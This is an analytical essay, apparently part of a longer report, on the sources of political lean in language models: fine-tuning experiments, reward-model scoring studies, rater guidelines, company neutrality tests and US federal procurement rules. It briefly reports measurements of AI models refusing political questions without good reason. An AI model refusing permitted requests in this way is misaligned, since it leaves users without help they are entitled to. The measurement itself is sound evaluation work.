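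The results of Kamal and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the political content of the data made no difference. They had not designed the political datasets to lean left or right, so there was no reason to expect those datasets to move models in one direction. The choice of dataset did matter, since Llama's economic score moved 3.2 points after training on maths problems but only 0.4 points after training on political questions. This may be because learning to solve equations or label film reviews changes how a model responds to questionnaires on any subject.

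The finding is a serious problem for any study that trains a model on slanted text and measures the shift in its Political Compass score without a control. If the score moves two points left after training on left-wing posts, the posts' politics may be the cause, but training on scientific summaries might have moved it just as far.

Training both a left-leaning and a right-leaning version partly solves this. Suppose that training on any text moves a model's score 2 points right, and that slanted content moves it another 3 points in the intended direction. The left-leaning version will end up 1 point left of the original model, and the right-leaning version 5 points right. Someone who compared each version only with the original might conclude that right-leaning data is five times as powerful. The 6-point difference between the two versions reflects the content, because the general effect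 of training is the same in both and cancels out.

IdeoINST and PoliTune both include this comparison, and in both the two versions moved apart on the Political Compass Test. Their main finding, that slanted content can change a model's politics, therefore holds up, but their figures for each separate shift are less reliable. IdeoINST's comparison is cleaner because the same model wrote both sets of answers to the same instructions. PoliTune's posts came from two websites with different users and writing styles, which could also have affected the scores.

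### How close the experiments come to real training data

The experiments differ greatly in how much slanted data they used and in whether they included a neutral comparison:

| Experiment | Slanted data | Political test | Neutral comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 100 to 1,000 answers, alone; 1,000 answers as 2% or 9% of a mixture | Written answers with a requested stance; Political Compass Test | Alpaca alone, for the mixtures |
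| Agiza and colleagues | 9,000 to 11,000 posts, or 2,300 to 2,800 pairs | Opinions on politicians and parties; Political Compass Test | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | IdeoINST answers on one topic | Written answers, labelled left or right | None |
| Graham and colleagues | 50 to 200 answers, alone; 200 as half of a mixture | Written answers on other subjects; OpinionQA | Balanced economics answers |
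| Weeber and colleagues | 20,000 agree-or-disagree examples | Agreement with statements; written summaries | None |
| Elbouanani and colleagues | 52,304 encyclopedia articles | Acceptance of users' arguments | None, but Wikipedia as a reference |
| Kamal and colleagues | Political datasets with no intended lean | Political Compass Test; 8 Values | Four neutral datasets |

Only Chen and colleagues' 2% mixture comes close to a realistic share, such as the 2.6% that *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* reports for Olmo 3's SFT data. Its content was much less realistic, because all 1,000 partisan answers took the same side on one topic, while Olmo 3's slanted documents came from both sides and covered many subjects.

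Slanted examples written by people make up a far smaller share. If OpenAssistant's volunteers produced about 190 slanted conversations, as the audit's average rate implies, they account for less than 0.01% of Olmo 3's 2.15 million SFT examples. The lowest share in the table is about 200 times higher. The experiments are more relevant to early models such as InstructGPT, for which contractors wrote many of the example answers. If 2% of its roughly 13,000 SFT examples were slanted, that would be about 260 answers, but nobody outside OpenAI can check the actual number.

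Because Olmo 3's training data is public, researchers could directly test the effect of the human-written data. They could repeat the SFT stage with neutral conversations in place of the slanted OpenAssistant ones and see whether the model's political answers change.

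## What reward models score highly

Researchers can also look for a political leaning partway through training, in the reward model, which developers train directly on preference data. A reward model scores any text, so researchers can give it two opposing political statements and compare the scores, whereas a chat model might refuse to answer or set out both sides. If left-leaning raters pass on their politics through the answers they choose, reward models trained on those choices should score left-leaning statements higher.

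### Scoring matched political statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, ran this test on three open reward models. They first had GPT-3.5 write TwinViews-13k, a set of 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topic. One pair, on family leave, contrasts requiring paid leave by law (left) with letting employers decide (right).

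All three reward models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and the gap was wider in the larger models. Fulay and colleagues suggested that reward-model training might therefore cause at least part of the left lean that earlier researchers had found in chat models.

The trend with size is weak evidence, because the three models also differ in base model and training data:

| Reward model | Parameters | Base model | Comparisons used for training |
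|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | About 0.4 billion | DeBERTa v3 | Answers based on web searches, summaries, Anthropic's 2022 data, synthetic pairs |
| RAFT | 3 billion | Open-LLaMA | Anthropic's 2022 data |
| UltraRM | 13 billion | Llama 2 | GPT-4's ratings, Reddit votes, summaries, part of Anthropic's 2022 data |

With only three models, chance alone would put the leads in order of model size one time in six. But *Large Means Left* (2025) reports a similar pattern in chat models, with larger ones leaning further left on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice questionnaire.

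All three reward models learned at least partly from the choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers. The RAFT model apparently used no other comparisons, so its left lean is the best evidence here that raters' choices affect a reward model's politics, although its base model could also be responsible. The sources listed for OpenAssistant's *reward model deberta v3 large v2* do not include rankings by the project's own volunteers, so the model is weaker evidence about volunteers than its name suggests.

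UltraRM, the largest of the three, learned much of what it knows from another language model. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, give the breakdown of its 749,702 comparisons:

| Source of the comparisons | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's ratings | 340,025 | 45% |
| Votes on Reddit | 198,556 | 26% |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers, on helpfulness | 118,263 | 16% |
| OpenAI's contractors, on summaries | 92,858 | 12% |

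Paid raters therefore supplied about 28% of the data. GPT-4 scored answers four at a time, rating each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A political lean in GPT-4 could have affected its scores, even though none of these criteria mentions politics.

*Identifying Political Bias in AI*, an article about the study in Communications of the ACM, describes all three models as trained on data that people had annotated, but people did not annotate nearly half of UltraRM's data. The article quotes Fulay as wondering whether "human preference labeling" introduces political bias.

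Cui and colleagues also trained a version of UltraRM on GPT-4's ratings alone. It predicted people's preferred answer about 67% of the time, compared with 71% for the version trained on the full mixture. Scoring TwinViews with both versions would show whether the human choices in the mixture added to the left lean.

### Differences between topics

Fulay and colleagues used a regression across the three models to estimate how much higher the left-leaning statements scored on each topic. The table below adds their topic-specific effects to the overall effect. The last column uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert each score difference into the share of raters who would choose the left-leaning statement. These shares are only a rough guide, since the three models score on different scales.

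| Topic | Lead of left-leaning statements | Predicted share choosing the left-leaning statement |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 | 80% |
| Animal rights | 1.36 | 80% |
| Infrastructure | 1.08 | 75% |
| Labour unions | 0.67 | 66% |
| Minimum wage | 0.60 | 65% |
| Death penalty | 0.48 | 62% |
| Immigration | 0.35 | 59% |
| Taxation | −0.13 | 47% |

The left-leaning statements scored higher than the conservative ones on every topic in the regression except taxation. Each topic's coefficient in the paper's table shows only how that topic differs from the overall effect, although according to the caption, a positive coefficient marks a topic where conservative statements score higher. Immigration, for example, has a positive coefficient, but its conservative statements still scored lower.

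Fulay and colleagues conclude that the reward models favour the right on taxation. However, a rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the right's lead only about one standard error from zero, so the models may favour neither side.

If raters' party loyalties had produced the left lean, it would probably be more even across topics. Democrats and Republicans disagree sharply about both immigration and taxes, yet the models favor left-leaning statements most on climate, animal rights and infrastructure. The answers raters had to choose from, or the wording of the test statements, could explain some of the unevenness.

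### How fair the pairs are

The comparison depends on the two statements in a pair being equally well worded. Fulay and colleagues report telling GPT-3.5 to keep the statements similar in style and length, but their published prompt contains no such instruction, only a request for 50 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, each with a topic.

In some of the published pairs, the statements differ in quality as well as politics. On public transport, the left-leaning statement calls for affordable services to reduce congestion and pollution. The right-leaning one calls for as little investment as possible and for people to rely on private vehicles, without giving a reason. A reward model that favors constructive or well-supported answers would score the left-leaning statement higher for reasons that have little to do with party.

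Two of the researchers read random samples of the statements and found none that were apolitical or on the wrong side. They also used a small Google model to classify each statement as liberal or conservative. On average, it gave the correct label a probability of 0.81 for the left-leaning statements but only 0.65 for the right-leaning ones. Some of the right-leaning statements used language more typical of the left, such as one defending parents' freedom to choose early education that fits their values. If reward models score that style highly, such statements would make the left's lead smaller, while caricatures of conservative positions would make it larger.

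TwinViews also has no balanced statements. PRISM's raters tended to prefer balanced answers, so a reward model might score a balanced statement above both statements in a pair. The gap between the two partisan statements would then matter much less in training a chat model.

### Reward models trained only on facts

Fulay and colleagues then tried to remove the raters' opinions altogether. They trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets:

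- TruthfulQA, with questions that tempt people to repeat misconceptions, such as what happens if you say "Bloody Mary" three times in front of a mirror.
- FEVER, with claims based on Wikipedia, such as that Usain Bolt is a sprinter.
- SciQ, with science questions, such as what the ozone layer protects the Earth from.
- A set of 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini.

People, including crowdworkers for SciQ, wrote some of this material. But the right answer was supposed to depend on facts, so nobody had to say which answer they preferred.

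The researchers trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open base models, on each dataset. They trained each of the 12 combinations five times, holding back a different part of the data each time, and used the resulting reward models to score the statements in TwinViews. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements had the higher average score. The gap usually grew with model size. This trend is more convincing than the one across the three existing reward models because the models compared here came from the same family and had the same training data.

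The 12 results are not independent, however, because the Pythia models all learned from the same collection of text and scored the same statements. If GPT-3.5 wrote the left-leaning statements in a way that sounds more factual, all 12 combinations could show a left lean for that reason.

### Why training on facts might favour the left

Fulay and colleagues removed the political items they found in the factual datasets before training the models, so those items cannot explain the lean. To find them, they searched for political keywords and checked the matches by hand. About 2% of TruthfulQA was political, and less than 1% of each of the other datasets. SciQ had 35 items on climate change, including one whose correct answer was that human actions are the main cause of recent global warming.

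They also considered writing style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used words like "not" more often, a reward model might learn to give low scores to text containing them. To test this, they trained a simpler model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar left lean after training on the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, so style may explain the result for that dataset. On the other three datasets, its scores had no clear relationship to those of the Pythia models.

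This test could have missed a broader feature of style, because the simple model could detect only repeated words and phrases. Many of the published falsehoods deny or restrict something. One denies that chameleons can change colour, and another denies that a film has ever had male actors. Several right-leaning statements in TwinViews also oppose or restrict something, such as the one limiting marriage to a man and a woman. A large language model might learn that restrictive claims tend to be false, however they are worded. This explanation is speculative, but rewriting TwinViews so that left-leaning and right-leaning statements propose and oppose things equally often would test it.

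The topic results do not support very well another explanation, that left-leaning claims are more often true or fit better with scientific knowledge. If this were the main reason, the models trained on facts should favour the left most on climate change, where the left's position draws heavily on science. Instead, they favoured the left most on labour unions (by 0.23, compared with 0.07 on climate change), and they favoured the right by 0.15 on the death penalty. Many of the statements are also about what the government should do, which facts alone cannot settle.

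Communications of the ACM suggests that the base model may already associate truth with certain political views. For instance, news articles and encyclopedias might use the same style for facts and for left-leaning positions. Training a reward model to recognise truth would then strengthen that association. Larger models might have learned it better, which would fit the trend with size.

Researchers could test whether the base model associates truth with the left by training the same models to prefer the false statements. If it does, these models should favour the right. A version trained with randomly chosen winners would also be useful, because Kamal and colleagues found that neutral training data can move a chat model's political score. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) proposes a more general cause, that alignment itself produces a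 left lean. Fulay and colleagues left the question of the cause open.

### What reward models inherit from their base models

Christian and colleagues provide stronger evidence that base models affect what reward models score highly. They studied ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They had each one score possible one-word answers to 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half the versions were about the best thing and half were about the worst.

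The words came from lists that psychologists use to measure values. "Agency" words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual goals, while "communion" words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. For questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing.

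The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, so the two groups' averages were about two-fifths of a standard deviation apart. If the scores were normally distributed, a random score from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ, so the groups overlap a great deal. Even in the Llama-based models, communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring answers, by an average of 3.7 to 2.3. In the Gemma-based models, the averages were 5 and 0.

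One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma. When scoring answers about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom", while the Gemma-based model favored variations of "Love". Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the probabilities that the underlying language models assigned to these words, including in the versions trained only to predict text, before instruction tuning.

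In a controlled experiment, they then trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma with the same preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed early in training, and then stayed roughly constant without closing.

More data further reduced the gap between Llama and Gemma. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another collection, it took roughly 100,000 to largely overcome the gap. Anthropic's crowdworkers produced about 162,000 comparisons, not far above that level. Even 100,000 did not close the gap between Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, which favoured communion more strongly than Gemma did. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method was designed to preserve more of the base model.

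Both the left and the right appeal to agency and communion, so a preference for either doesn't indicate a political leaning. "Freedom" appears in arguments for both gun ownership and abortion rights, and "family" in arguments for both traditional marriage and paid parental leave. Christian and colleagues also tested words for five moral values. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. In the research behind these lists, liberals tend to stress care and fairness, and conservatives give more weight than liberals to authority, loyalty and sanctity, so each base model combines values associated with both sides.

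The experiment shows that values can pass from a base model to a reward model even when the preference data is identical. Christian and colleagues did not score TwinViews or any other political statements, so they have not shown that the left lean in Fulay and colleagues' models came from the base models. The answers they scored were also single words, which are far simpler than a chatbot's reply about the minimum wage.

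### Whose survey answers reward models match

Not every test of reward models finds a clear left lean. Elle (2025, *Reward Model Perspectives*) used seven open reward models, including UltraRM, to score the answer options for 493 OpinionQA questions. Elle converted each model's scores into probabilities and compared them with the answers of different groups of Americans, using a similarity measure like that of Santurkar and colleagues.

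The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People who supported neither major party and people with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while people with more extreme ideologies and members of some religious groups ranked low. The high-ranking groups are nearly the opposite of the educated, well-paid liberals whom OpenAI's chat models matched in 2023. The order of the groups was fairly similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 overall and 0.83 for political parties.

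The reward models could produce these results without favoring Southern opinions. If a model gives all the listed answers similar scores, the conversion gives them similar probabilities, and this even spread best matches groups whose members disagree most with one another, whatever they believe. People with strong ideologies tend to agree with their own side, so they would match badly even if the model had no political leaning. Checking which answer each model scored highest would help rule this out.

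A model can also look progressive on one test and not on another. UltraRM favored the left by the widest margin of the three models that Fulay and colleagues tested. But on StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes, Elle found that it usually scored stereotyped sentences higher than sentences that contradicted the stereotype. One item describes an Arab man from the Middle East and offers continuations that call him a pacifist or probably a terrorist. One other reward model also usually favored stereotyped sentences, while at least three showed no such preference.

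Elle also told the models to judge as a member of a particular group, such as a supporter of a given party. This rarely brought their scores closer to that group's opinions, and most models matched better without the instruction. A developer who wanted a reward model to represent conservatives would probably need to change its training rather than just the prompt.

Elle collected most of the data in 2024, and the three models in Fulay and colleagues' first test date from 2023. Newer models use different base models and often more AI feedback, so these scores cannot show how current reward models lean.

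### What remains for raters' politics to explain

A reward model's political leaning is poor evidence about the politics of its raters. Left-leaning raters would be expected to produce the left lean found in existing reward models, but reward models trained on facts also leaned left, without anyone choosing between political opinions. Identical preference data also produced reward models with different values when the base models differed. UltraRM's scores may also reflect GPT-4, which supplied more of its comparisons than all the paid raters together.

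Raters' choices could still have added to a lean from the base model, or reduced it. The models trained on preferences favored left-leaning statements by a larger average margin than those trained on facts, but the two groups' scores are on different scales, so the difference means little.

Researchers could separate these effects fairly cheaply by training some copies of a base model on Anthropic's comparisons and others on the same pairs with the winners chosen at random. If both sets of copies favoured left-leaning statements equally, the crowdworkers' choices would not be the cause. If the copies trained on the real choices leaned further left, those choices must have contributed, though perhaps because the crowdworkers preferred a polite or constructive style that the left-leaning statements happened to share.

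Fulay and colleagues did not use their reward models to train chat models, so their study does not show how much of any political lean in them would carry over to a chatbot. That would depend on which answers the chat model wrote during training and how often those answers favored one political side.

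## Rater guidelines, safety goals and company policy

Raters apply their employer's instructions as well as their own views, so a political leaning in preference data may come from whoever wrote the instructions. Written instructions matter even more with AI feedback, where a model replaces the raters and one page of principles can guide hundreds of thousands of its judgments. Since 2025, some companies have published how they train and test their models for political neutrality, and the US government has made neutrality a condition for the models it buys.

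### Instructions for raters

Ouyang and colleagues told OpenAI's contractors to judge whether InstructGPT's answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. The OpenAssistant organisers wrote separate rules for each of their volunteers' tasks. The two sets of guidelines differ most on contested topics:

| | InstructGPT | OpenAssistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Physical, psychological or social harm to people; damage to property, the environment or important institutions | Encouraging violence, breaking the law, helping with self-harm, revealing private information |
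| Politeness | Treat people with kindness and respect; do not denigrate groups | Stay polite and friendly, even to a rude user |
| Contested topics | No rule about giving several viewpoints | Give at least two common viewpoints, and present neither as the assistant's own |
| Choosing between answers | Consider which answer you would rather get from a customer assistant | Put accuracy and helpfulness first, and do not rank by personal beliefs |

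Suppose a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage. Reply A says yes, because everyone who works deserves a living wage. Reply B explains that supporters point to cleaners' pay, opponents point to small shops' costs, and economists disagree about job losses. A Democratic volunteer for OpenAssistant may agree with all of A, but if she follows the guidelines she will rank B first, because A gives one viewpoint as the assistant's own. A Republican volunteer who follows them would make the same choice, and both would also prefer B to a reply that only opposed an increase.

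The Democrat has more freedom under OpenAI's instructions. Reply A is polite and contains no false statement, so she could reasonably prefer to receive it. Neither set of guidelines settles a choice between two balanced replies that use different terms or put different arguments first, so raters' politics can still influence their choices even when they follow the rules.

The InstructGPT instructions in the table come from the final tests, in which truthfulness and harmlessness usually took priority. Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data. A contractor who thought an answer useful but slightly offensive might therefore have preferred it when labelling training data and marked it down in the tests.

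It is also hard to tell from the data whether guidelines changed anyone's choices. PRISM's participants received no guidelines on what makes a good answer but still tended to prefer balanced answers.

### Written principles in place of raters

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers described a way to train a model to be harmless without people judging which answers were harmful. It had two stages:

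1. The model answered a prompt designed to draw out something harmful. It then criticised its own answer according to a written principle and rewrote it. The researchers used the rewritten answers for supervised fine-tuning.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers. A language model read each pair with one of 16 principles, picked at random, and judged which answer fitted the principle better. These judgments became preference data for a reward model.

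People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. The principles were short and general. One was to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give, and several listed racism and sexism among the things to avoid.

A principle based on what an ethical person would say doesn't specify whether that person would support a higher minimum wage, so the judging model's choice between polite arguments for and against an increase depends on its earlier training.

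OpenAI encountered this problem when it compared people's preferences with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Participants ranked four answers to each prompt, and a model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec. In its account of the project, OpenAI acknowledged that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Earlier raters' preferences can therefore still influence a system that no longer uses human raters.

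### The argument that aligned models must lean left

In 2025, the researcher Thilo Hagendorff went further than blaming particular raters or guidelines. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* is his argument that any model trained to be harmless and honest will lean left. It has these premises:

1. Developers align models by training them to be helpful, harmless and honest.
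2. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, harassment and exclusion, which are aims that progressives stress.
3. Honesty means following the best evidence and expert consensus. This puts models at odds with climate denial and opposition to vaccines, which are more common on the far right.
4. Values that conservatives stress, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity, are missing from developers' alignment documents.

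Hagendorff concludes that models' left lean is a predictable result of alignment, and that researchers who treat it as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment. He rejects neutrality as a goal because he thinks genuine neutrality would imply moral relativism or indifference to harm. He also cites research that links left-wing governments with lower military spending, less inequality and better public health, and argues that ethical theories centred on avoiding harm tend to favour left-wing policies.

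The first premise is well supported. Chalkidis found that the developers of all six model families he studied defined alignment by helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. But he also found that they rarely explained which aim takes priority when these conflict, and that it was often unclear who had chosen the aims. "Harmless" is therefore a loose enough term for companies to apply it quite differently.

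The second premise is much weaker, because people on the left and right both want to prevent harm but often disagree about what causes it and who suffers. One person thinks first of the harm to a woman who cannot get an abortion, and another of the harm to the fetus. Voters worried about violent crime and voters worried about police violence both want to avoid harm. Preventing harm becomes a left-wing or right-wing aim only once someone decides which harms count and how much.

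One company might tell its raters to mark down stereotypes about minorities and misleading claims about the climate, while another might tell its raters to mark down swearing, mockery of religion and advice that undermines parents. Both could honestly describe their models as harmless, but the second model would probably score further right on a political questionnaire. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, more conservative raters tended to be stricter about swearing and more lenient about prejudiced posts, so the categories a company chooses to penalize affect whose standards a "harmless" model meets.

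Hagendorff concedes that a "right-wing alignment" might emphasise community, authority and sacredness, but says developers do not currently consider those values. If developers could choose them, however, the left lean results from their choices rather than from alignment itself.

The honesty premise holds for some factual questions. An honest model has to say that human activity is warming the planet, even if more Republicans than Democrats object, and it must also correct false claims that are popular on the left. Facts alone can't settle how high the minimum wage should be or whether the death penalty is just, so an honest model can decline to take a side. It can still take harm seriously by describing in detail the harms that each side wants to prevent.

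The research on governments adds little to Hagendorff's argument. Left-wing governments may be more common in places that were already richer or healthier, and even if their policies caused the better outcomes, a model can avoid harming its users without recommending a party. Hagendorff also relies on Rozado's 2024 tests to argue that the lean arises in post-training. But Rozado called his results for base models inconclusive and later found a mild left lean in free text generated by base models.

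A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. The harms that companies have chosen to list so far may overlap more with the left's concerns than with the right's. The slanted documents in Olmo 3's SFT data that look like safety training would fit this.

Companies' choices reflect self-interest as well as ethics. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. Reputational harm depends on which customers, journalists and politicians complain, and that can change within a few years.

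### Anthropic's training and tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) offers some evidence that harmless models don't have to lean left. If they did, training them for even-handedness should either fail or make them harmful. Anthropic uses what it calls character training, in which reinforcement learning rewards answers that better match a set of written traits. It published seven traits about politics from those it had used since early 2024. One is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to respect "the importance of traditional values and institutions" alongside progressive views.

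The second of these contradicts Hagendorff's claim that leading companies, including Anthropic, have no instructions to honour tradition. It is a modest counterexample, because respecting tradition in a discussion does not go as far as putting it ahead of avoiding harm.

Anthropic also gives Claude a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes every conversation on the company's website. In the November 2025 version, Anthropic instructed Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and to be able to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Businesses that build their own products on Claude do not have to follow these standards.

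To measure the result, the company wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair covers a topic from opposing sides, such as Democratic and Republican health policy. The prompts include requests for essays, stories and jokes as well as direct questions about what the model would support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of answers. If a model wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, it got a low score for even-handedness.

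| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with its system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal. The comparison with GPT-5 is less fair, because Anthropic had just added the behaviour that the test rewards to Claude's system prompt, while GPT-5 had no system prompt. A company's stated aim is weak evidence of what its models do. When Meta released Llama 4, it said it wanted the model to understand and articulate both sides of contentious issues, and Hagendorff quotes this as a sign of the industry's direction, but Llama scored low on the test.

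Because Claude graded its own answers, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the same pairs as a check. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. High agreement shows that the models apply the instructions consistently, but they could still share a mistaken idea of balance because much of their training text is the same.

The test measures whether a model helps both sides equally well, not whether its own answers lean left. A model could write equally good essays for and against a higher minimum wage and still mostly suggest left-wing policies when asked for recommendations, as Rozado's chat models did. The percentages also don't show which side a model favoured when it failed. Anthropic did not include a version of Claude trained without the political traits, so its figures cannot show how much the training contributed.

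The results still count against the strong form of the inevitability argument. Claude's developers train it to be harmless, yet it refused only 3% to 5% of these requests and usually gave both sides similar help. It is less clear whether a harmless model can also be free of any lean in its default answers. In the later test by Khetan and Khetan, the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only a little further left than a deliberately balanced answer.

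### OpenAI's test and its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. The company took the topics from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural debates. The questions on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. For example, the neutral question about the Mexican border is what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged liberal version includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one includes the claim that the country is being invaded.

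GPT-5 graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another, when the user has not asked for that
- refusing a political question without good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI's own reference answers, written as examples of objectivity, scored above zero. The models were close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones.

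Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative prompts did. Elbouanani and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen and Llama models, which accepted arguments from left-wing users more readily. Such a model may look neutral on an ordinary questionnaire and still reinforce left-wing users' views more than right-wing users' views.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of answers showed signs of political bias. Most people use ChatGPT for things other than politics, so the figure is a poor measure of bias in political conversations. For example, if 1% of answers were about politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

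Because OpenAI wrote the reference answers to illustrate its own Model Spec, the test measures how well the models follow company policy. A low score would not reassure a conservative who thinks the policy itself leans left. One way to address this objection is to have people from both parties judge the answers. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford's business school and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. Prompting could make many of the models more neutral, and more users trusted the neutral answers.

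OpenAI has since rewritten the policy. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, groups the company's guidance for models under five values: staying faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's agency, and taking care in their work. The company dropped most of its detailed style rules but kept objectivity as one of its stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one because it guesses that the user would like it. That rule directly addresses the problem with charged prompts, though OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

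The new values also fit Hagendorff's first premise less well. OpenAI explains human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That idea is as easy to find in conservative arguments about school choice as in liberal ones about abortion. However, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the practical change is small. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, he calls the new version philosophically similar to the old one and notes that the five values often conflict. He also contrasts the spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more emphasis on character.

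### US rules for government purchases

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14319*, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025. It applies to language models that federal agencies buy, not to those that companies sell to the public. Agencies may buy only models developed according to two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

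The order also forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. This would cover a company that told raters to reward left-wing answers, but the word "intentionally" would make it much harder to apply to an unplanned lean that came from web text or raters' own tastes. A company can meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations.

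On December 11, 2025, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending issued detailed guidance. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), every new contract for a language model must include terms on the two principles. An agency must request at least four things from the seller:

- the policy on acceptable use
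- a summary document about the model, system or data
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can ask about content filters, the methods and results of bias tests, and activities before and after the base model stage that affect accuracy. The guidance suggests, for example, testing for bias with pairs of prompts on political topics, which is essentially what Anthropic does.

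Neither the order nor the guidance requires a company to disclose who wrote its example answers or rated its models, how it chose those people, or what instructions they received. The rules on training data are also loose. The summary document often outlines the training process, but the office notes that few sellers produce separate documents for the model, the system and the data. A company could therefore comply without publishing a description of its preference data.

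One item in the optional list lets agencies ask about any training or development outside the United States, including the type of work and the country, and this might indirectly cover raters. If agencies counted rating as development, OpenAI would have had to mention contractors in countries such as the Philippines and Bangladesh when it sold them a model like InstructGPT. That would reveal where the raters lived, but not their views or the instructions they were given.

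Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts little scrutiny. The first criticism is serious because companies' tests define bias differently, and each company can report the test on which its models do best.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, has been turning the principles into a standard contract clause. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, a revised draft required contractors to ensure that models are "developed and monitored" in line with the principles, and exempted models built into common commercial products. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had major objections to the draft, including to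 its principles on unbiased AI.

The GSA issued its clause at the start of October 2026, before formal rulemaking and with some changes in response to public comments, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The language took effect on October 19, according to Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. Later that month, the Pentagon sent its buyers guidance on the same two principles, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Agencies base their contract terms on the budget office's guidance, which will expire on December 11, 2027 unless the office's director extends it.
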